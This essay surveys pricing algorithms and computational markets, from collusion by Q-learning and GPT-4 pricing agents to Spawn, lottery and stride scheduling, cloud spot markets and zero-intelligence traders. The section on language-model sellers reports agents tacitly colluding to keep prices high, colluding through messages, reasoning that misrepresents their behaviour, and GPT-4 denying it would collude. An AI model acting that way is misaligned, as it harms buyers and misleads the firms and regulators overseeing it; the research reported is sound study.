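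Online retailers have continued to reprice at very different speeds. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) used hourly prices for allergy medicines from five major online retailers. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown explained that some retailers changed prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. Faster retailers reacted to slower ones and charged substantially less, but Brown and MacKay concluded that this difference in speed could raise all the retailers' prices.

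For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose seller B can always reprice after seller A. B's best reply is a quarter of (12 + A's price), so A knows that B will charge more if A does. A charges 4.29 and earns 32.1, while B charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. The faster seller charges less than its rival, but both charge more than when they set prices at the same time.

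Neither seller has colluded or punished anyone. Seller A would gain nothing by merely matching B's speed, because both would then return to charging 4. This may be one reason the arms race hasn't made all retailers equally fast, although a seller would still like to be the faster one.

Evidence from petrol stations points more towards collusion. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In areas with two competing stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The delay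 is less certain than the price data because the adoption dates are estimates.

### How punishment sustains high prices

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learning sellers would learn to collude without any instruction to do so. The market they used also appears in later work on language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give its demand equation, which for two sellers with a unit cost of 1 is

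units sold by seller i = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The two products are similar but not identical, so a slightly cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. The equation gives the following profits.

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both price competitively | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 |
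| Seller undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 |

A seller that undercuts once gains about 7. If its rival responds by charging the competitive price for even a single round, the seller loses about 11. So a seller that cares about future profits will keep its price high, provided it expects to be punished for cutting it. The Q-learning programs learned such strategies by themselves. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own, then returned to high prices over several rounds.

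Critics doubted that pricing programs would learn to collude outside a simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would take decades at one price an hour. Practice is also costly, because a program has to try many unprofitable prices. Once a Q-learning seller is in use, competitors can exploit it. John Asker and colleagues found that the program's design matters too, and that just building in the fact that lower prices increase sales could change the outcome substantially for Q-learning sellers.

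A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, but what the program learned there might not work against real rivals. Fish and colleagues answer the objection about training time more persuasively by pointing out that language models are already trained when a firm starts using them.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, plus its own notes from the previous round. Its input did not include the demand equation or the fact that its rival was a program, and the two agents couldn't exchange messages.

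Fish and colleagues told every agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. In one version of the prompt, they added that it should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In another, they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the wording about profitability, and the sellers came close to monopoly profits. Some of those agents charged more than a monopolist would. When asked, they correctly described how lower prices affect sales, so they hadn't simply overlooked the effect.

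To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then replaced an agent's notes with a sentence that warned against price wars and reran the next round. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both changes are small next to a monopolist's markup of about 0.92, but they show that what the agents wrote affected their prices.

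The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the wording about profitability, an agent whose rival cut its price by 1 cut its own by 0.10 in the next round, and about half of that cut persisted in each round after that. With the other wording, the initial response was only 0.02. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a system of rewards and punishments, but it is a weak one. Even at the stronger rate, a seller that undercut the monopoly price once would gain about 7 and lose less than 3 through its rival's later cuts. The estimate averages over mostly ordinary price changes, and agents may react more sharply to a large cut. Still, their expectation of a price war may keep prices up more than actual punishment does.

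The main experiment used a model that is now old, but Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also found similar results in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders collude by bidding low. They name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, as companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. None of the experiments shows what these companies' pricing systems do, and real markets have changing costs, new competitors and far more products.

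### What makes collusion easier or harder

Collusion weakens sharply as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents told to value future profits set prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% above it with four, and 3% above it with five. Agents told to care only about the present set competitive prices. These results fit the theory that the threat of punishment sustains collusion, because a seller in a larger group gains more customers by undercutting and has a smaller share of the high profits to lose.

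Mixing different kinds of program can also break up collusion. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired language-model agents with Q-learning sellers, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds, because the Q-learners didn't respond to the language models' attempts to cooperate. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite some differences between the sellers' agents. Variety therefore seems to help most when the programs learn in different ways, and using language models from different companies may not be enough.

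Agents collude more easily when they can communicate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which language-model sellers in a double auction colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, published a related experiment in 2026 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Fish and colleagues, models in that experiment colluded by communicating through means other than prices. The agents reached something like an ordinary cartel agreement, which is a more familiar danger than tacit collusion.

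Coordination can occasionally benefit buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose programs set both prices and advertising bids. If the programs learn to bid less against each other, the sellers' costs fall, and prices may fall too. The study's Amazon data are consistent with this, because heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices where customers found it harder to search.

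| Condition | Favours undercutting | Favours high prices |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Sellers maximise immediate profit | Sellers value future profits and expect retaliation |
| Number of sellers | Five or more language-model agents | Two or three |
| Speed | Equally fast sellers undercut and never reset | One seller is reliably faster, or rivals quickly follow a price rise |
| Type of program | Language models face Q-learners | Sellers use the same kind of program |
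| Communication | Sellers see only prices | Sellers can exchange messages |
| Instructions | Prompts mention undercutting and sales | Prompts warn against losing profit |

These are tendencies, and the trial-and-error sellers are an exception to two of them. They kept prices near the monopoly level even though there were five of them and they had no foresight.

### What competition law can reach

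Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. Greenwald and Kephart noted in 1999 that their trial-and-error sellers did nothing illegal, because they never communicated. People who agree on prices still break the law if they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a seller of posters on Amazon who had done this.

Authorities have recently focused on pricing programs that competitors share. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, uses their private data. Since January 2026 a California law has prohibited firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Neither measure clearly covers the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, which acted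 separately, used only public prices and were not told to cooperate.

The law is even less able to address the effect that Brown and MacKay described. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that this harm may be more serious than collusion in some respects, because a single firm with a better algorithm can cause it. Prices would then be higher because each firm responded lawfully to its competitors.

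Regulators could still hold firms responsible for understanding their own agents. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company could not claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understood its pricing technology.

A firm would learn more about whether its pricing agent will collude by testing it in a simulated market than by checking its prompt, reading its reasoning or asking it. The firm can calculate the competitive price in such a market, and can run the agent against copies of itself and against other programs. Banning certain words from prompts would be difficult, since the wording that raised prices most in Fish and colleagues' experiment only told the agent to protect profits. Reading an agent's reasoning can mislead too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*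 describes a comparison in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Asking the model directly is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, its answer was no.

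## Did auctions become the way computers share resources?

Auctions mostly did not become the way computers share resources. Operating systems and data centres now allocate processor time and memory mainly through weights, quotas and posted prices. But proportional sharing, which divides a resource among claimants in proportion to their funding or number of shares, developed partly from an attempt to make auctions work. That attempt began with Drexler and Miller's 1988 designs.

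### Bids that rise by themselves

In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller wanted to sell each slice of processor time to whichever program would pay most for it. The obvious design fails because a program has to be running to bid for the time it needs to run. They compared this to trying "to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Suppose a program leaves a sealed bid of 5 credits and goes to sleep. If the price stays at 6, the program never runs again, so it can't raise its bid.

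Their solution was a bid that rises while the program sleeps. The auction house keeps several "escalators", each of which raises the bids on it at its own fixed rate:

bid at time t = initial bid + escalation rate × (t − time of bidding)

At the start of each time slice, the program with the highest bid runs and pays the amount of the second-highest bid. Urgent programs use a fast escalator, which raises their bids quickly, and pay more on average. Programs that can wait use a slow one, so their bids usually win when the price is low. One escalator keeps bids fixed, for work worth doing only below a certain price.

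The auction house also caps initial bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the cap, no new bid can overtake it, so every program that can pay will eventually run.

Drexler and Miller worked out what share of the processor each program would get. Suppose the price is steady at P credits per slice, and a program's bid rises on an escalator by R credits per slice, starting again from zero after each win. The program wins about once every P/R slices, so it gets a fraction R/P of the processor. Since programs eventually spend everything they bid, the price equals the sum of the rates at which all the bids rise. If there are three escalators, with rates of 1, 2 and 3, and ten programs use each, the price is about 60 credits. A program on the fastest escalator then gets a twentieth of the processor, three times as much as one on the slowest.

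On average, this auction is a form of proportional sharing. If every program follows the simplest strategy, bidding zero on the fastest escalator, they take turns. This is the round-robin scheduling that Miller and Drexler criticised in *Markets and Computation*, so the auction improves on it only when programs bid differently.

### Memory for rent

Memory needed a more complicated market because programs hold on to it. In Drexler and Miller's design, a landlord ranks requests for space from highest rent offered to lowest and fills the memory from the top of the list. The rent offered in the first request that doesn't fit becomes the rent for everyone. If no request may exceed 1% of the memory and demand is high enough, at least 99% of the memory is always in use.

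Objects pay their rent from the fees they charge other objects for services. An object that others rarely use but may need, such as one holding plans for an asteroid impact, charges them a retainer. An object that no other object refers to has no income, so it falls behind on its rent and the landlord evicts it. This replaces ordinary garbage collection, in which the system finds and deletes data that no program can reach any more.

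Rent also solved a hard problem in garbage collection: detecting a ring of useless objects spread across several companies' machines. Each object refers to the next, so they all appear to be in use. Moving the whole ring to one machine would reveal that the objects are useless, but the companies would have to hand private data to one another. Under the rent system, the ring has no outside income, so it runs out of money without anyone inspecting it.

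Retainers created a new problem, because when several programs rely on the same object, each can save money by leaving the others to pay for it. Drexler and Miller proposed that the object add a surcharge to each use and distribute the proceeds as dividends to whoever had paid retainers. The right surcharge depends on how often programs will use the object, so the scheme included incentives for them to forecast their own use honestly.

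Drexler and Miller were frank about the weaknesses:

- An object that runs short of money sends alerts to its clients, which may have to alert their own clients in turn. If the chain is long, the landlord can evict a useful object before the money arrives.
- Objects have a reason to quote storage costs that are too low, as contractors do to win a job.
- Objects could embezzle money or misreport earnings, so many of the rules work only among objects that trust one another.
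- The memory market needs far more computation than ordinary garbage collection, which makes it unsuitable for small objects.

They had also never run the code they published for the alerts. They described the designs as scaffolding for a first market and expected better strategies to replace them. They argued that making roughly the right decision inefficiently could still be better than making the wrong one efficiently.

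### Spawn, a working market

The Spawn system, which ran on Sun and DEC workstations at Xerox PARC, tested part of this argument. Each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds, in a sealed-bid, second-price auction. The winner had the machine to itself for that slice. If nobody else bid, the winner paid nothing. A running task could keep the machine for another slice by paying the going price, because Spawn could not move a task to another machine or restart one that had stopped.

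A user's main program received a steady income and divided it among the tasks it had started, which could divide their shares among tasks of their own, forming a tree. No task could create or destroy money. The tree grew when prices were low, because a program's tasks could afford more machines, and shrank when prices rose.

Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with Monte Carlo simulations, which are easy to split up because they average many independent random trials. On one to nine machines, Spawn completed trials at 89.7% of the rate the same machines achieved without it. Doubling the time slices to 120 seconds cut the overhead from 10.3% to 7.6%. Most of the overhead came from detailed logging and a single file server that supplied all the programs.

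Prices also behaved much as expected. In one test, three programs received a total of $0.06 of Spawn's currency per second and bid on six machines, so each machine should have earned $0.01 per second. The measured average was $0.0098. The average has to be close to $0.01 if programs spend what they receive, so this result shows that money kept circulating, but not that machine time went to the most valuable work. In a more informative test with two kinds of machine, programs valued the faster kind 1.4 times as highly as the slower kind, and its price settled at about 1.7 times the slower kind's price.

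Programs received machine time roughly in proportion to their funding:

| Test | Share of funding | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 simulated machines, three programs | 3 : 2 : 1 | 2.95 : 1.77 : 1 |
| 36 simulated machines, three programs | 10 : 5 : 1 | 12.11 : 4.68 : 1 |
| Six real machines, an urgent program added to two others | 70% for the urgent program | about 60% |

Larger networks had more trouble when each machine dealt only with its neighbours. Well-funded tasks tended to start close together, which raised prices in some neighbourhoods while others stayed cheap. Waldspurger and colleagues fixed this by having each task fund only its two most cost-effective subtasks, but machines' earnings still took longer to even out in larger networks. Spawn also had no protection against forged money or cheating.

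### Why the price kept swinging

Waldspurger and colleagues found the more serious flaw when they studied a repeated auction with three bidders. The bidders received $1, $2 and $3 per auction, and each always bid everything it had saved. The price averaged $6, the sum of their incomes, but kept swinging between $3 and $8.

A few rounds under the same rules show the cause. A receives $3 per auction, B $2 and C $1. They start with no money, and A wins ties.

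| Auction | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 | C | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | B | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 | A | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | A | 5 |
| 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 | A | 7 |

Between auctions 8 and 9, the price falls from $7 to $3, although nobody's income or need for the machine has changed. B and C have just spent their savings, so A has no serious rival. Unlike in Huberman and Hogg's model, information delay plays no part, because every bid is current.

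Changing the rule for breaking ties was enough to raise the standard deviation of the price from $0.82 to $1.14. Over a long run the three bidders won in the ratio 3.43 : 2 : 1, fairly close to the ratio of their funding, but their shares varied widely over short periods.

The auction format was partly to blame, but so was the way these programs bid. A second-price auction rewards bidders for offering what a slice of processor time is worth to them, whereas these programs offered their whole balance. But a program that just wants as much time as its income will buy has no obvious separate value to put on each slice. Auctions also required every bidder to exchange messages with the machine before each decision, which would add too much overhead for very short tasks.

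Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that the auction was a roundabout way to reach a simple result. In the long run, each bidder got time roughly in proportion to its income, and the price equalled the sum of the incomes. A scheduler could produce both results without bids by dividing the time in proportion to funding.

### From auctions to lotteries

Carl Waldspurger, who had moved from Xerox PARC to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this idea in two forms. The first was lottery scheduling, in which each program holds a number of tickets, and before every time slice the scheduler draws one at random and runs the program that holds it. In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) describe a version they built for Mach, an experimental operating system, and report that its overhead was comparable to that of Mach's standard scheduler.

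A lottery is fair on average but uneven over short periods. A program with a share p of the tickets can expect to win np of the next n slices, with a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p))

A program with a sixth of the tickets wins about 17 slices in 100, give or take 4. Waldspurger (1995), in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, simulated two programs with 7 and 3 tickets for a million slices. The program with 3 tickets once waited 49 slices for its turn.

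The second form, stride scheduling, removes the randomness. Each program has a stride, which is inversely proportional to its tickets, and a running total called its pass. The scheduler always runs the program with the lowest pass, then adds that program's stride to it. Take three programs, A, B and C, with 3, 2 and 1 tickets. Their strides can be 2, 3 and 6, and each pass starts at the same value as the stride:

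1. A has the lowest pass (2), so it runs and its pass becomes 4.
2. B is now lowest (3). It runs and its pass becomes 6.
3. A runs again, and its pass becomes 6.
4. All three are level at 6, so they run in turn: A, then B, then C.

The order A, B, A, A, B, C then repeats. The programs have the same funding ratio as in the three-bidder auction, but every six slices now divide exactly 3:2:1. In the test with 7 and 3 tickets, the program with 3 never waited more than 4 slices. When many programs hold very unequal numbers of tickets, stride scheduling can still run the one with the most tickets several times in a row, so Waldspurger added a version that groups programs in a tree and spreads their turns more evenly.

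Lottery and stride scheduling kept several features of a market. Programs can transfer tickets, much as objects in Drexler and Miller's design gave the objects working for them access to an expense account. A group of programs can also issue tickets in its own currency, so issuing more dilutes only the shares of the group's own members. But there is no bidding, and a program can't save unused tickets to get more processor time later.

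Research on computational markets, including Spawn, was only partly responsible for the success of proportional sharing. The core calculation in stride scheduling came from earlier work on sharing network links among streams of packets, known as fair queueing. Linux, the most widely used operating system on servers, has divided processor time by weights since 2007, in a design that also draws on fair queueing.

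### A tax on idle memory

Waldspurger later worked at VMware, whose ESX software lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. ESX gave every virtual machine a number of shares in the computer's memory. When memory ran short, it took pages (small blocks of memory) from the virtual machine with the fewest shares per page. That ratio acts as a price, in shares, for each page a virtual machine holds.

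Pure proportional sharing has an obvious weakness here. A virtual machine with many shares can hoard memory it isn't using while a busy one struggles. Waldspurger (2002), in *Reclaiming Idle Memory*, described a tax that makes idle pages count for more than active ones. For a machine with S shares and P pages, of which a fraction f are active, the adjusted price is

ρ = S / (P × [f + k(1 − f)]), where k = 1/(1 − τ)

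Here τ is the tax rate. At the default rate of 75%, k is 4, so an idle page counts as four active ones.

Suppose two virtual machines have 1,000 shares and 100 pages each. One uses all its pages, so its price is 10 shares per page. The other uses only 20, and its price is 1,000 / 340, or about 2.9. ESX therefore moves pages from the idle machine to the busy one until their prices match. If the busy machine can use everything it gets, it ends up with 148 pages and the idle one with 52. The idle machine still has 32 spare pages, which protect it if it suddenly becomes busy.

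In a test on a real server, two virtual machines with equal shares each received 179 megabytes of memory, although one was idle. Raising the tax on idle memory from zero to 75% increased the busy machine's throughput by over 30%.

Like Drexler and Miller's rent, the tax discourages holding idle memory. But nobody has to earn money, negotiate or forecast, because the software estimates activity by checking a random sample of pages. The tax also deletes nothing, and a machine that becomes active again can regain its full share. In a later white paper, VMware still described setting memory by shares, along with a reservation (a guaranteed minimum) and a limit.

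### Markets between strangers

Shares are enough when one administrator can decide who deserves what. Drexler and Miller were more interested in open networks, where owners need a reason to let strangers use their machines. Regev and Nisan (1998), in *The POPCORN Market*, tried to build a market for processor time between strangers on the internet, and it ran for more than a year. A person could sell time by opening a web page that ran pieces of other people's programs in the browser. The seller earned "popcoins" or could take payment in kind, such as playing an online game while the page used the computer.

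POPCORN offered three kinds of auction. The first was a repeated second-price auction. The second was a double auction similar to the escalators, in which buyers' offers rose and sellers' asking prices fell automatically until a pair met. The third was a clearinghouse, which collected offers for a fixed period and then made all trades at a single price.

In simulations, the clearinghouse achieved on average 96% of the gains possible for a planner who knew every future offer in advance. The other two did less well because they often matched a buyer with an expensive seller just before a cheaper one arrived. The clearinghouse's prices were also steadier, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the average, compared with 33% in the double auction. These results support both Spawn's critics and its defenders, since an auction's stability depends heavily on its rules. But the simulated traders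 were honest and mostly had one job each to trade, so the results are weak evidence of how self-interested bidders would behave.

The working system had more basic limits. Its central market could handle only about 70 buyers and sellers on a local network. Jobs had to run for at least several seconds, and preferably tens of seconds, to be worth sending. Sellers could cheat, because the test that measured how much work a computer had done ran on that computer. Many computer owners also turned out not to need payment. In 1999 SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, began to attract millions of volunteers who let it use their computers' idle time for free.

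Two later projects set up markets among researchers. Mirage, which started around 2004, auctioned time on 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Users bid virtual money to use groups of sensors for a chosen period. Some learned to game the rules, for instance by bidding very little until a rival appeared.

Tycoon came from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, where Huberman then worked. Its users chose how fast to spend money on each machine, and each received a share of the machine equal to their spending rate divided by everyone's combined rate. This was proportional sharing again, except that users could change their shares by spending faster or slower.

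### Why these markets stalled

In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed that researchers returned to market-based allocation every few years but that it had not caught on in practice. One reason was that simpler methods already existed. A market isn't useful when there is enough capacity for everyone, and when there isn't, an administrator can often set shares or priorities more easily than users can work out what to bid.

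Bidding is also a burden. In 1999, Shapiro pointed out in *Economics-Based Approaches in Multi-Agent Systems and Distributed Information Networking* that owners of important programs would have good reason to think carefully about their bids, but would have to decide quickly as conditions changed. Shapiro considered it an open question whether such a market could run on a large system at a reasonable cost. If virtual money buys nothing outside the system, users have little reason to save it, and whoever hands it out still decides who gets the machines.

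The best reply is that markets let users save their money for when they most need computing time. Suppose two researchers have equal shares of a cluster, and one has a deadline on Friday while the other has a deadline the following Wednesday. Fixed shares give each of them half of the cluster whenever both are working, so neither gains by waiting. If they had money they could save, the second researcher could hold back until Friday and then buy more time before Wednesday. Fixed shares also give users no reason to move from a crowded resource to an idle one. Shneidman and colleagues thought it was a good time to try markets again, and several groups were then designing them for shared research networks such as PlanetLab, which linked computers at universities around the world.

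### Google's internal auctions

Google tried a market where the timing problem was largest. In 2009 Murray Stokely and colleagues described an experiment in which the company's engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of processor time, memory and storage in different clusters of machines. A program simulated a clock auction, which raises the price of every resource in excess demand until the remaining requests fit the supply. Reserve prices were higher in busy clusters, to steer teams towards quieter ones.

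Many teams moved, but others paid large premiums to stay, which revealed how much engineering work a move would have required. An administrator could hardly have known this in advance, so the experiment is good evidence for Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

The auction set quotas, however, and did not decide which program ran from one second to the next. In 2015 Google described Borg, the system that runs its clusters, which at the time typically had about 10,000 machines each. Teams bought quota at a given level of priority, typically for months, and a central scheduler then placed their jobs. Low-priority jobs could use spare capacity but had to give way to higher-priority ones.

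This is the clearest evidence against the argument in *Incentive Engineering* and *Markets and Computation* that auctions would be needed because computers would become too numerous and complex for central scheduling. Computers did become far more numerous and complex, but central scheduling improved enough to cope, at least within a single company. Prices proved useful for slower decisions, such as how much capacity each team should have and where.

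### Amazon's spot market

Amazon's cloud service offered the public something like Spawn. In December 2009 it began selling spare computing capacity as "spot instances", usually at a large discount to its standard price. Customers set the most they would pay per hour. While the spot price stayed below that limit, the customer's virtual machine ran and the customer paid the spot price. If the price rose above the limit, Amazon shut the machine down.

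Amazon said that the price followed supply and demand. In 2011 Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion in Israel analysed its published price histories and found reason to doubt this. Prices mostly moved within a narrow band, and when they were expressed as a fraction of the standard price, the pattern was very similar across machine types and regions. That would be unlikely if the markets were independent. The researchers concluded that Amazon probably set most prices at random within the band, through a hidden minimum price that changed over time.

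The researchers could see only prices, not bids or spare capacity, so their conclusion was an inference. A minimum price is also a normal part of many auctions. But if they were right, Amazon's own program usually generated the prices that customers studied for signs of demand.

In November 2017 Amazon largely gave up the auction. Spot prices now adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand, and customers no longer need to bid, although they can still set a maximum price. Amazon interrupts a machine mainly when it needs the capacity back. The change made costs more predictable, but a customer with urgent work can no longer keep a machine by outbidding others. Amazon still uses price to encourage flexible customers to use spare machines, but it uses its own software to choose who loses one when capacity runs short.

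### The escalator returns

In March 2020 Dan Finlay, a co-founder of the digital wallet MetaMask, proposed using Drexler and Miller's idea of rising bids on Ethereum. Until August 2021, Ethereum's users named a fee for each transaction, and those who offered too little could wait for hours or have to submit it again. This is close to the sleeping-bidder problem of 1988. Finlay's proposal, EIP-2593, credited the agoric papers. A user would set a starting fee, a maximum fee and the period over which the offer would climb from one to the other. For example, an offer that rises from 10 to 50 over 20 blocks would stand at 30 after ten blocks. Users would pay their own bid, not the second-highest as in the original design.

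Like Amazon, Ethereum chose a posted price over an auction. It adopted EIP-1559, whose base fee adjusts automatically, and EIP-2593 lapsed without taking effect. Both proposals addressed the same complaint, but EIP-2593 would have had software bid for users, while EIP-1559 shows them a price they can accept or refuse.

### Who gets computing power for AI agents?

Posted prices also dominate the market for the computing power that AI agents use in 2026. Most agents run on models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host. These companies charge a published price per token (a word or part of a word) and limit each customer's tokens or requests per minute. When demand exceeds capacity, customers hit these limits or wait, and the listed price stays the same.

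The companies do charge more for urgent work. Work that can wait up to a day typically costs half the standard rate, and customers who need reliably fast answers can pay extra for priority. This partly serves the purpose of Drexler and Miller's slow and fast escalators, but with a few fixed prices instead of a moving one. The fixed prices encourage customers to delay work that isn't urgent, but they don't rise when a particular afternoon is unusually busy. The largest buyers avoid this problem by reserving capacity in advance under long contracts.

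Auctions are still used in minor parts of this market, mainly for renting the graphics processors that run AI models. On Vast.ai, where owners rent out their machines, customers can bid for cheaper time that the owner may interrupt. The highest bidder's job runs and the others pause, much as in Spawn. On Akash, a network that uses its own cryptocurrency, a customer describes a job and machine owners bid against each other to offer the lowest price.

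Language-model agents could remove one obstacle to such auctions by doing the bidding that people found tiresome. They would have to bid well and save more through better timing than they spend on deciding what to bid.

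## How capable must an agent be to trade well?

Miller and Drexler expected the first programs in a computational market to be much simpler than human traders. The success of human markets was therefore weak evidence that markets of programs would work, and they wrote in *Markets and Computation* that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone". They had to know how little ability a trader needs.

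Later experiments suggest that how capable an agent must be depends on the task. Finding an efficient price in an auction with strict rules takes very little intelligence. Bargaining in open conversation takes more, and the more capable agent tends to get the better deal. Resisting deception is harder still, and some recent language models remain easy to mislead.

### Business agents

Miller and Drexler cited laboratory double auctions in which people reached efficient prices even though they couldn't talk and were trading abstract tokens with no history or quality to judge. Programs without language or general knowledge might therefore do as well. But the same simplifications limit the evidence, because most real goods differ in quality and most real sellers can talk.

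For harder markets, they proposed that simple programs hire "business agents" to trade for them. Suppose a program needs a lookup table, which it could store in several ways, some faster and some more compact. An agent specialising in lookup tables would, like an estate agent, know what is on offer and what to ask. It could supply a trial table, record how the program uses it, and later switch to a more suitable kind. Many programs would share each agent, so none would have to pay its full cost.

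A simple program then needs a way to choose a good agent. It could hire another agent to choose, but then it would have to choose that one. Miller and Drexler answered that a program's author could give it a fixed adviser from the start, and competition would tend to eliminate programs with poor advisers. That may be acceptable for programs, which are easy to replace, but it is less reassuring for a person whose agent makes bad deals.

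### Traders that bid at random

The most striking evidence that simple agents can trade well came from Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They replaced the people in a laboratory double auction with programs that named random prices. Some could name any price. Others had a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost.

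Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from the trades as a percentage of the largest possible gain. In the earlier example of a market for workstation time, programs A, B and C valued the time at 9, 7 and 4 credits, and three owners would accept no less than 3, 5 and 8. The price of a trade just divides the gain between buyer and seller, so efficiency depends only on who trades.

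| Trades | Total gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A buys from the 3-credit owner, B from the 5-credit owner | 6 + 2 = 8 | 100% |
| B buys from the 3-credit owner, A from the 8-credit owner | 4 + 1 = 5 | 63% |
| A buys from the 8-credit owner, B from the 5-credit owner, C from the 3-credit owner | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 50% |

Now suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and trade whenever the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If they have no budget constraint, everyone eventually trades, including C and the 8-credit owner, who should both stay out. The total gain is then always 4, so efficiency is 50%.

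With the constraint, each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its own value, and each seller asks for a random amount between its cost and 10. Efficiency now averages about 95%. When A meets the 3-credit owner, they agree 29% of the time because a wide range of prices suits both, but A and the 8-credit owner agree only 3% of the time. The trades that create the most value therefore tend to happen first, even though no agent is looking for them.

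In Gode and Sunder's experiments, the constraint alone raised efficiency to nearly 100%, about as high as human traders achieved. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure. The exact rules matter, though. Their auction cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every trade, which helped random traders by making them draw new prices.

### Where random bidding fails

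High efficiency doesn't guarantee sensible prices. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Cliff and Bruten could predict the size of this gap from probability theory, without running the market.

For example, suppose ten sellers each have one unit that cost them 2, and five buyers each value a unit at 8. Only five of the sellers can sell, so the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 2. Suppose instead that sellers ask random prices from 2 to 10, buyers bid random prices from 0 to 8, and each trade takes place midway between the bid and the asking price. These sellers never undercut one another, and the average price is 5. Efficiency is still 100%, because all five buyers get a unit. But each buyer gains only 3 on average, about half of what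 it should gain when sellers compete.

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trader called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence-plus". Each ZIP trader has a profit margin, so a seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20. The trader raises or lowers its margin after seeing what others bid and whether they trade. This small amount of learning brought prices much closer to those human traders reach.

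Even less ability can be enough for a trader who relies on others. In the early 1990s, the Santa Fe Institute offered $10,000 in prize money in a contest between trading programs. The winner, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited until the best bid and the best asking price were close together, then took the deal. It beat programs that used statistical forecasts and machine learning. If every trader used this strategy, however, nobody would make an offer until trading was about to close. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, later drew a general distinction between market outcomes that hold up whatever the traders' intelligence and those that are sensitive to it.

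### Software against people

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), by Raj Das and colleagues at IBM, including Kephart, reports the first experiments to put people and programs in the same double auction. Each of the six experiments had equal numbers of people and programs. In two of them the programs used ZIP. In the other four they used a rule called MGD, which estimates from recent trading how likely others are to accept each price and picks the price with the highest expected profit.

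The programs earned more than the people every time. On average, they made 102.6% of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, while people made 87.6%. The programs' extra 2.6% came from the people they traded with. People lost more than the programs gained, though, so some of the possible gains from trade were not realized. Das and colleagues had not expected this loss, because all-human and all-program markets had both been almost perfectly efficient.

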